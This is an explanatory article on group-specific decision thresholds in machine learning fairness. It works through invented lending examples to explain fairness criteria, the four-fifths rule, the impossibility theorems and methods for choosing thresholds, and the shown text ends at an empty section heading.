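# Group-specific decision thresholds: fairness and economic value

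## What is a group-specific decision threshold?

A group-specific decision threshold is a cut-off on a numerical score that applies to one demographic group only. Lenders, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to score people, then use a cut-off to decide who gets a loan, a job, a place or release. A decision-maker using group-specific thresholds keeps the model and its scores unchanged but sets, say, one cut-off for women and another for men, rather than a shared threshold for everyone. The usual aim is to narrow a measured gap between the groups, such as a gap in approval rates. Using separate cut-offs may reduce the decision-maker's total gain from its decisions, which for a lender is its profit.

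### From score to decision

A credit model takes what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and payment history, and returns a score, ideally an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores at or above it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning (2023), gives the standard justification. If the score is the probability of a good outcome given everything the lender knows, the best decision rule is generally a threshold on that score. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. It is one half if approving someone who defaults costs as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid, and higher if bad approvals cost more.

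A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and its model gives only four different scores. Each repaid loan earns $100 and each default loses $300, so a loan breaks even at a 75% chance of repayment. If the lender cared only about profit, it would set the same threshold for both groups, at 80%.

| Score (chance of repaying) | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
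|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 100 | 60 |

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts decisions against outcomes. For group A at a threshold of 80%, it looks like this:

| Group A, threshold 80% | Repays | Defaults | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 70 |
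| Declined | 15 false negatives (FN) | 15 true negatives (TN) | 30 |
| All | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Four rates come straight out of these counts. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the lender approves. The true positive rate is the share of repayers it approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. The positive predictive value looks from the other direction, at the share of approved people who repay. The same arithmetic for group B, at the shared threshold and at a lower one of 60%, gives:

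| Rate | Formula | A at 80% | B at 80% | B at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 70/100 = 70% | 50/100 = 50% | 60/100 = 60% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 60/75 = 80% | 42/60 = 70% | 48/60 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/25 = 40% | 8/40 = 20% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 60/70 = 86% | 42/50 = 84% | 48/60 = 80% |

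Readers of the literature should check which outcome each paper counts as "positive". Studies of default or reoffending often use the term for the bad outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

### Four fairness criteria and the 80% rule

Demographic parity means equal selection rates. The shared threshold doesn't achieve this, since it approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. Lowering the threshold for group B to 60% raises that group's approval rate to 60%. To reach 70%, the lender would also have to approve ten of the forty applicants who score 30%, presumably by lottery, since their scores are identical. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also object that demographic parity can rule out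 perfectly accurate decisions. In this example, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would violate it by approving 75% of group A and 60% of group B.

Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. People who would repay then have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. With thresholds of 80% for group A and 60% for group B, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but these thresholds produce rates of 40% and 30%. One threshold per group can rarely equalize both rates, so Hardt and colleagues randomize some decisions.

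Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values, so that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group. The shared threshold comes close, with repayment rates of 86% and 84%, while the pair of thresholds that gives equal opportunity has rates of 86% and 80%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses the same term but also requires that declined applicants would repay at the same rate in every group.

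The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, in US employment regulation is a looser version of demographic parity based on ratios. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (2024) that date from 1978, federal agencies generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio is 50/70, or 0.71, with its shared threshold, and 60/70, or 0.86, with the lower threshold for group B. Agencies may still find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice, and may discount a ratio below 0.8 that rests on small numbers. The rule concerns hiring, but machine learning researchers have adopted the 0.8 figure as a convention. The rule may lose its official standing, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports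 that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these.

### Base rates and calibration

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the good outcome, here 75% for group A and 60% for group B. Differences in base rates are what set the criteria against each other. Writing p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value equals

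TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Suppose the lender achieved equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40% in both groups. Then 86% of approved applicants in group A would repay, but only 75% of those in group B, which violates predictive parity. The formula shows that equalized odds rules out predictive parity whenever base rates differ and the lender approves some repayers and some defaulters.

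A score is calibrated within groups when a given score means the same probability of a good outcome in every group. The invented scores have this property, since 24 of the 30 people who score 80% in each group repay. Ordinary training often produces scores that are close to calibrated within groups. *Classification* describes a random forest, a standard model, trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Such calibration depends on the model being able to detect group membership, either directly or through other features.

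Calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity under a shared threshold. Benger and Ligett emphasize that this is true even if every score equals the true probability. In the lender's table, 40 of the 70 people approved in group A score 90%, compared with 20 of the 50 approved in group B. The approved members of group A are therefore slightly safer borrowers on average, even though everyone approved met the same threshold.

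Many commonly used scores are not probabilities. The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied run from 300 to 850. A common cut-off for prime-rate loans, 620, corresponded in their data to an 18% rate of default on any of a person's accounts, but to only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan. Judging how strict a threshold on a raw score is therefore requires converting the score into the probability of a specific outcome.

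That translation can differ between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examined COMPAS, a tool that gives higher scores to people it predicts are more likely to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women at seven reoffended about as often as men at five. A shared threshold on the raw score therefore holds women to a harsher standard of risk, and setting the women's threshold two points higher would hold both sexes to roughly the same standard. If a score is calibrated within groups, however, different thresholds do set different standards of risk. An institution's use of group-specific thresholds therefore reveals little unless one knows what its scores mean in each group.

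### What the method needs

Moving thresholds is a form of post-processing, which changes a trained model's decisions without retraining it. Pre-processing methods change the data before training, typically to remove information about group membership. In-processing methods add a fairness constraint or penalty to the training itself. The boundaries between these categories and ordinary modeling work are somewhat loose. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, notes that searching for better thresholds can count as either post-processing or routine model tuning. Post-processing also includes "reject-option" methods, which *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, discusses alongside thresholds. These methods revise only the uncertain cases near the decision boundary.

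In-processing can preserve the most value because it includes the fairness criterion in training, but it requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline. Post-processing works even when the user cannot inspect or retrain the model. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluated early warning systems of this kind, which outside vendors control. One method it tested tuned a single shared threshold for a weighted mix of fairness and accuracy, which had little effect. With 70% or more of the weight on fairness, the search settled near a threshold of 0.50 and in effect reproduced the decisions the system already made. Changing a shared threshold moves every group in the same direction, which limits how far it can close a gap between them. Fitting a separate model to each group's scores also changed almost nothing for the well-represented groups. Both results come from one setting, and neither method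 chose group-specific thresholds to meet a fairness criterion.

To choose such thresholds, a lender needs the scores, group membership and eventual outcomes of past applicants. Hardt and colleagues note that aggregate counts are enough, and each new decision then requires only the applicant's score and group. But the lender has to know each applicant's group and use it openly, which creates legal risk. Outcomes are even harder to obtain, because a lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. The credit data above partly avoid this problem by recording default on any account, including accounts with other lenders. Recorded outcomes can also be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrest records, which can overstate reoffending in groups that the police arrest more readily for the same offence.

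### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the debate over educational and employment tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that fairness lies in how an institution uses test scores, and that it could select fairly by applying different cut-offs to two groups. His criterion required the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Linn introduced equal positive predictive values without recommending them. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds. The work then largely stopped, leaving researchers with several incompatible definitions and no agreed way to choose among them. Cole later wrote that there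 had been "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness".

The 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues made group-specific thresholds a standard machine-learning tool. It gave equal opportunity and equalized odds their current names, showed how to compute suitable thresholds for any existing score, and applied the method to a sample of 301,536 credit scores, with race as the protected attribute.

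### Comparing threshold policies

A threshold policy sets one threshold for each group. Comparing policies on both profit and fairness requires the idea of a Pareto frontier. A policy is on the frontier if no other available policy is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. Four policies for the invented lender illustrate this.

| Policy | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Profit | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
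|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 80% | $4,800 | 10 points | 20 points |
| Q | 80% | 60% | $4,200 | 0 points | 10 points |
| R | 90% | 80% | $4,200 | 22 points | 4 points |
| S | 60% | 60% | $3,000 | 16 points | 42 points |

The two objectives are high profit and a small gap in true positive rates. Policy S is off the frontier because P and Q both earn more and leave a smaller gap. Policy R is also off the frontier because it earns the same as Q with a larger gap. Only P and Q are on the frontier. Moving from P to Q costs the lender $600 and closes a 10-point gap, but whether that is worthwhile can't be determined from the frontier.

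The result depends on the fairness measure. If fairness is measured by the gap in false positive rates, R beats Q because it earns the same $4,200 with a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 10. The frontier then consists of P and R. Q lowers the threshold for group B, while R raises the threshold for group A and gives group B no extra loans.

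## What happens to profit and fairness as each threshold moves?

A lender that lowers one group's threshold approves more people from that group, beginning with those who scored just below the old cut-off. The effect on profit depends on how likely those people are to repay, while the group's approval rate depends only on how many of them there are. A small move away from the most profitable threshold can therefore change approval rates noticeably and cost very little, but large moves quickly become expensive.

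### The break-even probability

Suppose a lender gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when a borrower defaults. Approving someone who will repay with probability p is then worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L = (G + L)(p − c), where c = L / (G + L).

The quantity c is the break-even probability of repayment. On average, the lender makes money by approving people whose probability of repaying is above c and loses money by approving people below it. In the previous section's example, c was 300/400, or 75%.

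If the score is calibrated within groups, it equals p in every group. The lender then earns most by approving everyone at or above c and nobody below it, regardless of group. The formula doesn't include group membership or how many people in a group score high or low. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) reach the same conclusion in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* for a bank whose applicants' chances of repaying depend only on their score. They also apply this reasoning to college admissions, where the gain might be alumni donations and the loss wasted scholarship money. If the score is miscalibrated for one group, c corresponds to a different score in that group.

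Rejecting someone may also bring a gain or a loss. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) let the decision-maker assign a value to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The best threshold is still a ratio calculated from these values, and it is the same for everyone. In their example, a correct approval is worth 1, a wrong approval −0.5 and any rejection 0, which gives a threshold of one third. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply similar reasoning to pretrial detention. If preventing a violent crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a court should detain defendants who have at least a 50% chance of committing one.

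All of this assumes that gains and losses are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that they may differ, giving the hypothetical example that detention might do more social harm when the defendant is black. If a lender earned $300 on every repaid loan but lost $700 on defaults in one group and $500 in another, its break-even repayment probabilities would be 70% and 62.5%, so it would set different thresholds even if it cared only about profit. If the lender were only short of capital, it would raise its threshold until it could fund everyone above it, but it would keep the same threshold for both groups because it would still want to lend first to the applicants most likely to repay.

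### A worked example

The example below is invented, except for the $300 gain from a repaid loan and the $700 loss from a default, which come from Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive demonstration of how thresholds work. Approving an applicant who will repay with probability p is worth $1,000 × (p − 0.7) on average, so the lender breaks even at p = 0.7. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and a calibrated score takes five values.

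| Chance of repaying | Average value of approval | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +$200 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.8 | +$100 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.7 | $0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.6 | −$100 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.5 | −$200 | 100 | 200 |

Group A has 760 people who would repay and group B has 670, so the base rates are 76% and 67%. The next table gives the results for each possible threshold.

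| Group and threshold | Profit | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.9 | $60,000 | 30% | 36% | 13% | 90% |
| A, 0.8 | $90,000 | 60% | 67% | 38% | 85% |
| A, 0.7 | $90,000 | 80% | 86% | 63% | 81% |
| A, 0.6 | $80,000 | 90% | 93% | 79% | 79% |
| A, 0.5 | $60,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| B, 0.9 | $20,000 | 10% | 13% | 3% | 90% |
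| B, 0.8 | $40,000 | 30% | 37% | 15% | 83% |
| B, 0.7 | $40,000 | 50% | 58% | 33% | 78% |
| B, 0.6 | $10,000 | 80% | 85% | 70% | 71% |
| B, 0.5 | −$30,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

As the threshold falls, the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all rise, because the lender approves more people and removes nobody. The positive predictive value falls, because the newly approved applicants are less likely to repay than those already approved. Profit rises while the new applicants score above the break-even point of 0.7, stays level when they score exactly 0.7, and then drops. Approving everyone still makes money in group A, whose base rate is above break-even, but loses money in group B, whose base rate is below it.

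Each group's results depend only on its own threshold, so the lender can combine any row for A with any row for B and add the profits. Four pairs earn the maximum of $130,000. The table below compares them with a fifth pair that equalizes selection.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Profit | Selection rates, A and B | B's rate relative to A's | Gap in true positive rate | Positive predictive values, A and B |
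|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | $130,000 | 80%, 30% | 37.5% | 48 points | 81%, 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | $130,000 | 60%, 30% | 50% | 30 points | 85%, 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | $130,000 | 80%, 50% | 62.5% | 27 points | 81%, 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | $130,000 | 60%, 50% | 83% | 9 points | 85%, 78% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | $100,000 | 80%, 80% | 100% | under 1 point | 81%, 71% |

The first four pairs give the lender the same expected profit, yet group B's selection rate relative to group A's ranges from 37.5% to 83%. Only the pair of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B meets the 80% minimum of the four-fifths rule, and both shared thresholds fall short. The whole difference comes from the 200 people in each group who score exactly 0.7, on whom the lender expects to break even. An analyst who looked only for the most profitable policy could choose any of the four, and software that breaks ties arbitrarily might choose the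 least equal one.

Lowering group B's threshold to 0.6 equalizes the two groups' selection rates at 80%. The lender then approves 300 more people at an average loss of $100 each, so its profit falls from $130,000 to $100,000. The true positive rates are also nearly equal, at 86% and 85%, so these thresholds nearly achieve equal opportunity. Thresholds of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B also equalize selection rates, at 30%, and yield the same profit.

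Part of that $30,000 is due to the coarse score, which forces the lender to approve all 300 people who score 0.6 or none of them. If the lender instead used thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B, then approved 100 of those 300 by lottery, both selection rates would be 60% and it would earn $120,000.

### The cost of a small move

Real scores usually take many more than five values, so few people sit exactly at break-even. The choice that left profit unchanged in the example then lowers it slightly, and a short calculation shows by how much.

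Let f(p) be the density of a group's scores, meaning the share of the group per unit of score around p. A density of 2 means that a band one percentage point wide contains about 2% of the group. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold from c to c − δ, where δ is small. It approves an extra share of about f(c)δ of the group. These people's chances of repaying run from c − δ up to c, so on average they are δ/2 below break-even, and each costs the lender (G + L)δ/2. For a group of N people,

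extra approvals ≈ N f(c) δ

cost ≈ N f(c) δ × (G + L) δ/2 = N (G + L) f(c) δ² / 2.

Raising the threshold by δ costs the same, except that the lender now forgoes small profits on people slightly above c.

The following figures use a group of 1,000 people, the same gain and loss as before, and a density of 2 at break-even. Spreading the 200 people at 0.7 evenly between 0.65 and 0.75 would give this density.

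| Distance moved from 0.7 | Change in selection rate | People affected | Average cost per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 points | 20 | $5 | $100 |
| 0.05 | 10 points | 100 | $25 | $2,500 |
| 0.10 | 20 points | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |

Moving the threshold twice as far doubles the change in selection and quadruples the cost. The first 10 points of selection cost $2,500 and the next 10 cost $7,500. For comparison, the lender can earn at most $40,000 from group B in the worked example.

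*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) derives the exact rate of change behind this rule. In the lender's case, raising the threshold slightly from t changes profit at a rate of N(G + L)(c − t)f(t). At break-even that rate is zero and profit is at its peak. Further from break-even, profit changes faster, because each additional person approved is a worse prospect than the last. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) finds the same shape for pretrial detention. When a court detains an equal share of every group, the value of its policy is concave in that share and rises ever more slowly to a single peak before falling.

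Changing the selection rate by a given amount costs less where scores cluster around break-even, because the threshold moves less. At a density of 1 instead of 2, the same 10-point change would cost $5,000. Moving both thresholds also costs less than moving one. If two groups have the same size and density, closing a 20-point gap by lowering one threshold costs $10,000. Lowering one and raising the other, so that each selection rate changes by 10 points, costs $5,000 in total, but half of the gap then closes because the lender rejects people it would otherwise have approved.

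The rule is an approximation that assumes the density barely changes between the old threshold and the new one. It measures distance from the break-even threshold, c, not from the lender's current threshold, so a lender currently well away from c can gain money by moving towards it.

Full equality may require moving the thresholds so far that the loss is no longer small. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate how far they would move for defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They assume that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so detention is worthwhile only when a defendant's risk is at least 25%. Equal detention rates would require thresholds of 16% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants, and equal false positive rates would require 17% and 31%. Under equal detention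 rates, the court would detain some white defendants with a 16% chance of committing a violent crime, well below the 25% that justifies detention.

### Equal selection against equal predictive value

Fairness measures can also conflict. Among the four most profitable threshold pairs in the worked example, the pair with thresholds of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B has the most similar selection rates but the least similar positive predictive values (85% and 78%). A shared threshold of 0.8 brings the predictive values within two points of each other, but group B's selection rate is then half of group A's.

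This conflict arises whenever group A scores higher than group B at every percentile. With a calibrated score, the positive predictive value is the average score of the people approved. If the lender approves the same share of each group, such as the top 40%, the people approved in group A have a higher average score, so group B has a lower positive predictive value. This holds whatever that share is. To equalize the predictive values, the lender has to approve a smaller share of group B than of group A.

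The worked example follows this pattern, except at the very top and bottom, where the two groups tie. At 80% selection the predictive values are 81% and 71%, and at 30% selection they are 90% and 83%. Because of the tie at the top, the lender could equalize both measures by approving only 100 people from each group, all scoring 0.9, but this would cut its profit to $40,000.

Some researchers doubt that a gap in these measures indicates unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that selection rates, error rates and predictive values average over everyone on one side of the threshold, but a lender's standard is visible only at the threshold itself. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. For example, the shared threshold of 0.7 gives predictive values of 81% and 78%, even though both groups face the same standard.

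A single threshold can produce large gaps between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied one risk threshold to the Broward County data and set it to detain 30% of defendants overall. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equal base rates would not necessarily remove such gaps. In a simulation by the same researchers, two populations had the same average risk, but one had more people at the high end. A shared threshold produced a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate in that population.

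### The impossibility theorems

Two results from 2016 and 2017 show that the conflict between fairness measures extends well beyond selection rates and predictive values. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a rearrangement of the previous section's formula for positive predictive value (PPV). With b for a group's base rate, it reads

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

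If a policy gives both groups the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must be proportional to b / (1 − b). In the worked example, this ratio is 76/24 for group A and 67/33 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be about 1.6 times group B's. A policy can still equalize any two of the three rates in principle. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible when base rates differ, but that the decision-maker should first check how large a gap in false positive rates would result.

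Chouldechova's result helped explain a public dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that people rated high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The two sides accepted the same numbers but disagreed about which of them should be equal across races. Chouldechova examined 6,150 of the Broward County defendants and found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. Among them, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, equal predictive values guaranteed unequal error rates.

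Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores, before anyone has chosen a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People with the good outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the bad outcome have the same average score in both groups.

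All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines. Let m₁ be the average score of people who repay and m₀ the average score of people who default, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so b = b m₁ + (1 − b) m₀ in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

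b_A − b_B = (b_A − b_B)(m₁ − m₀).

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this is possible only if everyone who repays scores 1 and everyone who defaults scores 0.

The scores in the worked example are calibrated, so they must fail at least one of the other two conditions, and they fail both. Repayers' scores average 78% in group A and 69% in group B, while defaulters' scores average 69% and 62%. A typical defaulter in group A scores about as high as a typical repayer in group B. The lender cannot change this by moving thresholds, because thresholds do not affect the scores.

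Neither theorem covers equal selection rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) covers them too, proving that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three broad requirements. The requirements are that scores have the same distribution in each group, that they have the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome, and that each score means the same thing in every group.

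For a single yes-or-no decision, a group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and declined applicants, weighted by the number of each. If the selection rate and both repayment rates were equal across groups, the base rates would be equal too. So when base rates differ, equal selection is incompatible with the stricter form of predictive parity that Benger and Ligett use, which requires equal repayment rates among declined applicants as well as approved ones. The ordinary form, which covers only approved applicants, can sometimes coexist with equal selection, but not when one group scores higher at every percentile.

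These theorems concern exact equality, but a decision-maker may accept approximate equality. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict remains when their conditions are relaxed slightly, since meeting all three approximately still requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are and how large a gap is tolerable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers found many models that roughly satisfied several supposedly incompatible measures. The invented lender can do the same with thresholds of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, which leave gaps of 10 points in selection rates, 9 in true positive rates, 4 in false positive rates and 7 in predictive values, at no loss of profit. However, the base rates here are only 9 points apart, and unusually many of the lender's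 applicants are exactly at break-even.

The theorems also take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models people who adjust their behavior to the decision rule, and constructs cases in which predictive parity and equal error rates both hold. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so unless the rule makes no false positives, people's responses must have made the groups' base rates equal. This is little help to a lender setting thresholds for this month's applicants, because their chances of repaying are already largely settled.

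Researchers disagree about what the impossibility results imply. Kleinberg and colleagues regard each of their conditions as a natural meaning of fairness, and conclude that almost any score can reasonably be called biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the theorems mainly reveal conflicts between flawed criteria, and that decision makers can still treat equally risky people alike. On either view, a claim that a threshold policy is fair means little unless readers know which measures its author checked. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. The lender's thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6 would look excellent in a report on selection rates or true positive rates, but they produce the widest gap in predictive value of the five pairs compared above.

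## How are the thresholds chosen, and can another method do better?

Many pairs of thresholds can satisfy the same fairness criterion, so a lender that has chosen a criterion wants the most profitable pair. Finding that pair is usually quick because only one or two numbers need to vary. This section uses the same worked example as the previous one, with 1,000 applicants in each group, a $300 gain from a repaid loan, a $700 loss from a default, a break-even probability of 0.7 and a maximum profit of $130,000.

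### Demographic parity: search over one selection rate

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups, so the lender searches for the most profitable shared rate. To test a rate of 40%, it ranks each group by score, approves the top 40% of each and adds up the profit. The lowest approved score in each group is that group's threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure, proposed by Feldman and colleagues, that converts each score into a percentile within the person's group and applies one threshold to the percentiles. That percentile threshold corresponds to a group-specific threshold on the original scores.

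The lender doesn't have to try every rate, because profit rises to a single peak as the rate increases and then falls, like the value of the detention policies in the previous section. Ternary search finds the peak by computing the profit one third and two thirds of the way along the range of possible rates. The lender discards the bottom third of the range if the lower rate is less profitable, or the top third if the higher rate is, because the peak cannot lie there. It then repeats the process on the remaining range. Twenty rounds narrow the range to about 0.03 percentage points.

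At the peak, approving slightly more people from both groups neither gains nor loses money. The profit on the marginal applicants in one group exactly offsets the loss on those in the other. With a fine-grained calibrated score, group sizes N and thresholds t, this means

(N_A t_A + N_B t_B) / (N_A + N_B) = c,

so the average of the two thresholds, weighted by group size, equals the break-even probability. If the groups are equally large, one threshold is as far above break-even as the other is below it.

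In the worked example, profit peaks at $120,000 for any common selection rate from 50% to 60%. Within that range, each additional applicant approved in group A scores 0.8 and earns the lender $100, while each one in group B scores 0.6 and loses it $100. At 50%, the lender approves everyone in group B who scores 0.7 or more. In group A, it approves all 300 people who score 0.9 and 200 of the 300 who score 0.8, chosen at random.

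### Equal opportunity: read two ROC curves at one height

Equal opportunity is easiest to see on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. The curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where nobody reaches the threshold, to the top-right corner, where everyone does. Approving people at random gives a point on the diagonal between these corners. The better a score separates repayers from defaulters, the further its curve bends above the diagonal.

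To equalize true positive rates, the lender draws a horizontal line across both groups' curves. The point where the line meets each curve gives that group's threshold. The lender then moves the line up or down to the most profitable height.

This search also has a single best answer when the score is calibrated. At a given true positive rate, the lender approves a fixed number of repayers in each group, so its profit depends only on how many defaulters it approves. Hardt and colleagues draw a straight line that touches the group's ROC curve at its most profitable point. At any other true positive rate, the profit the lender loses is proportional to the horizontal gap between the line and the curve. The gap widens faster and faster in both directions from that point, so a ternary search over the true positive rate works.

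The balance at the peak differs slightly from the one for demographic parity. To approve one more repayer from people who repay with probability t, the lender has to approve 1/t people on average. With R for the number of repayers in each group, the thresholds then satisfy

R_A / t_A + R_B / t_B = (R_A + R_B) / c.

In the worked example, the best common true positive rate is 58%. At that rate, the lender approves 500 people in group B, as before, and about 515 in group A, earning about $121,500.

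### Equalized odds: why the lender needs a lottery

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so they must sit at the same point on the graph. With a fixed threshold, each group sits on its own curve, so the two can share a point only where their curves cross. The curves might cross only at the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues add that a crossing elsewhere may still be a poor choice. In the worked example, the curves cross at a false positive rate of about 9% and a true positive rate of about 24%, where the lender would earn only about $70,000.

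Randomizing between thresholds gives the lender more options. Suppose it assigns half of a group at random to a threshold of 0.9 and the other half to a threshold of 0.7. The group's two rates are then the averages of the rates at those thresholds, so its point lies halfway along the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve. By changing the thresholds and the share of the group assigned to each, the lender can reach any point in the convex hull of the curve, which is the area that such lines fill.

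The lender then finds where the two groups' hulls overlap, since it can achieve any point there for both groups. With concave curves, which calibrated scores produce, the upper edge of the overlap follows whichever curve is lower. The group whose repayment the score predicts worst therefore limits how well the lender can choose borrowers in both groups. The lender looks for the most profitable point on this edge.

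In the worked example, that point has a true positive rate of 58% and a false positive rate of 33%. Group B reaches it with an ordinary threshold of 0.7. Group A's curve passes above it, so the lender has to select borrowers in group A less accurately than the score allows. One way is to approve all 300 people who score 0.9, about 167 of the 300 who score 0.8 and about 55 of the 200 who score 0.7. The lender then rejects some people with an 80% chance of repaying and accepts others with a 70% chance, only to raise group A's false positive rate to group B's level.

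| Criterion | Approved in A | Approved in B | Rates equalized | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 500 | None | $130,000 |
| Demographic parity | 500 | 500 | Selection rate, 50% | $120,000 |
| Equal opportunity | about 515 | 500 | True positive rate, 58% | about $121,500 |
| Equalized odds | about 522 | 500 | True positive rate, 58%; false positive rate, 33% | about $116,700 |

To meet each criterion, the lender approves fewer people in group A than in the first row, and no more in group B. For demographic parity, it could instead approve 600 people in each group and make the same profit.

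The lender also uses a lottery under demographic parity and equal opportunity, but only because hundreds of applicants share each score. Each of these criteria fixes one rate per group, which a single threshold could match if the scores were fine-grained enough. Equalized odds fixes two rates per group, so the lender would still need a lottery even with finer scores.

A lender that buys only yes-or-no recommendations has no score to threshold, and may need to decide some applications by lottery even to achieve equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues handle this case by changing some recommendations at random. They choose four probabilities: the chance of approval after a "yes" and after a "no" in each group. Finding the best four is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that software solves quickly.

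### Mapping the whole frontier

Each of these searches finds one policy. A lender that wants to see the whole Pareto frontier can use a grid search, as Wilms and Heitz describe. It evaluates every combination of thresholds on a fixed grid, then discards those that are off the frontier, which is most of them.

With 100 possible thresholds per group, two groups have 10,000 combinations and four groups have 100 million. But the lender only has to calculate 100 sets of results per group, and can then add one set from each group to get the results for any combination, as in the worked example.

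Wilms and Heitz point out that the distribution of true repayment probabilities within each group is enough to locate the frontier, without a good prediction for each person. Estimating one distribution per group is arguably much easier than building an accurate model. An auditor could use these distributions to check how far an existing system falls short of the best achievable policy. Running a policy on the frontier still requires accurate individual scores.

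Any frontier estimated from data is somewhat uncertain. A lender that tries thousands of threshold combinations on a small sample will favor some that did well by luck, so it should choose thresholds using one set of past applicants and test them on another.

### Accepting a smaller gap

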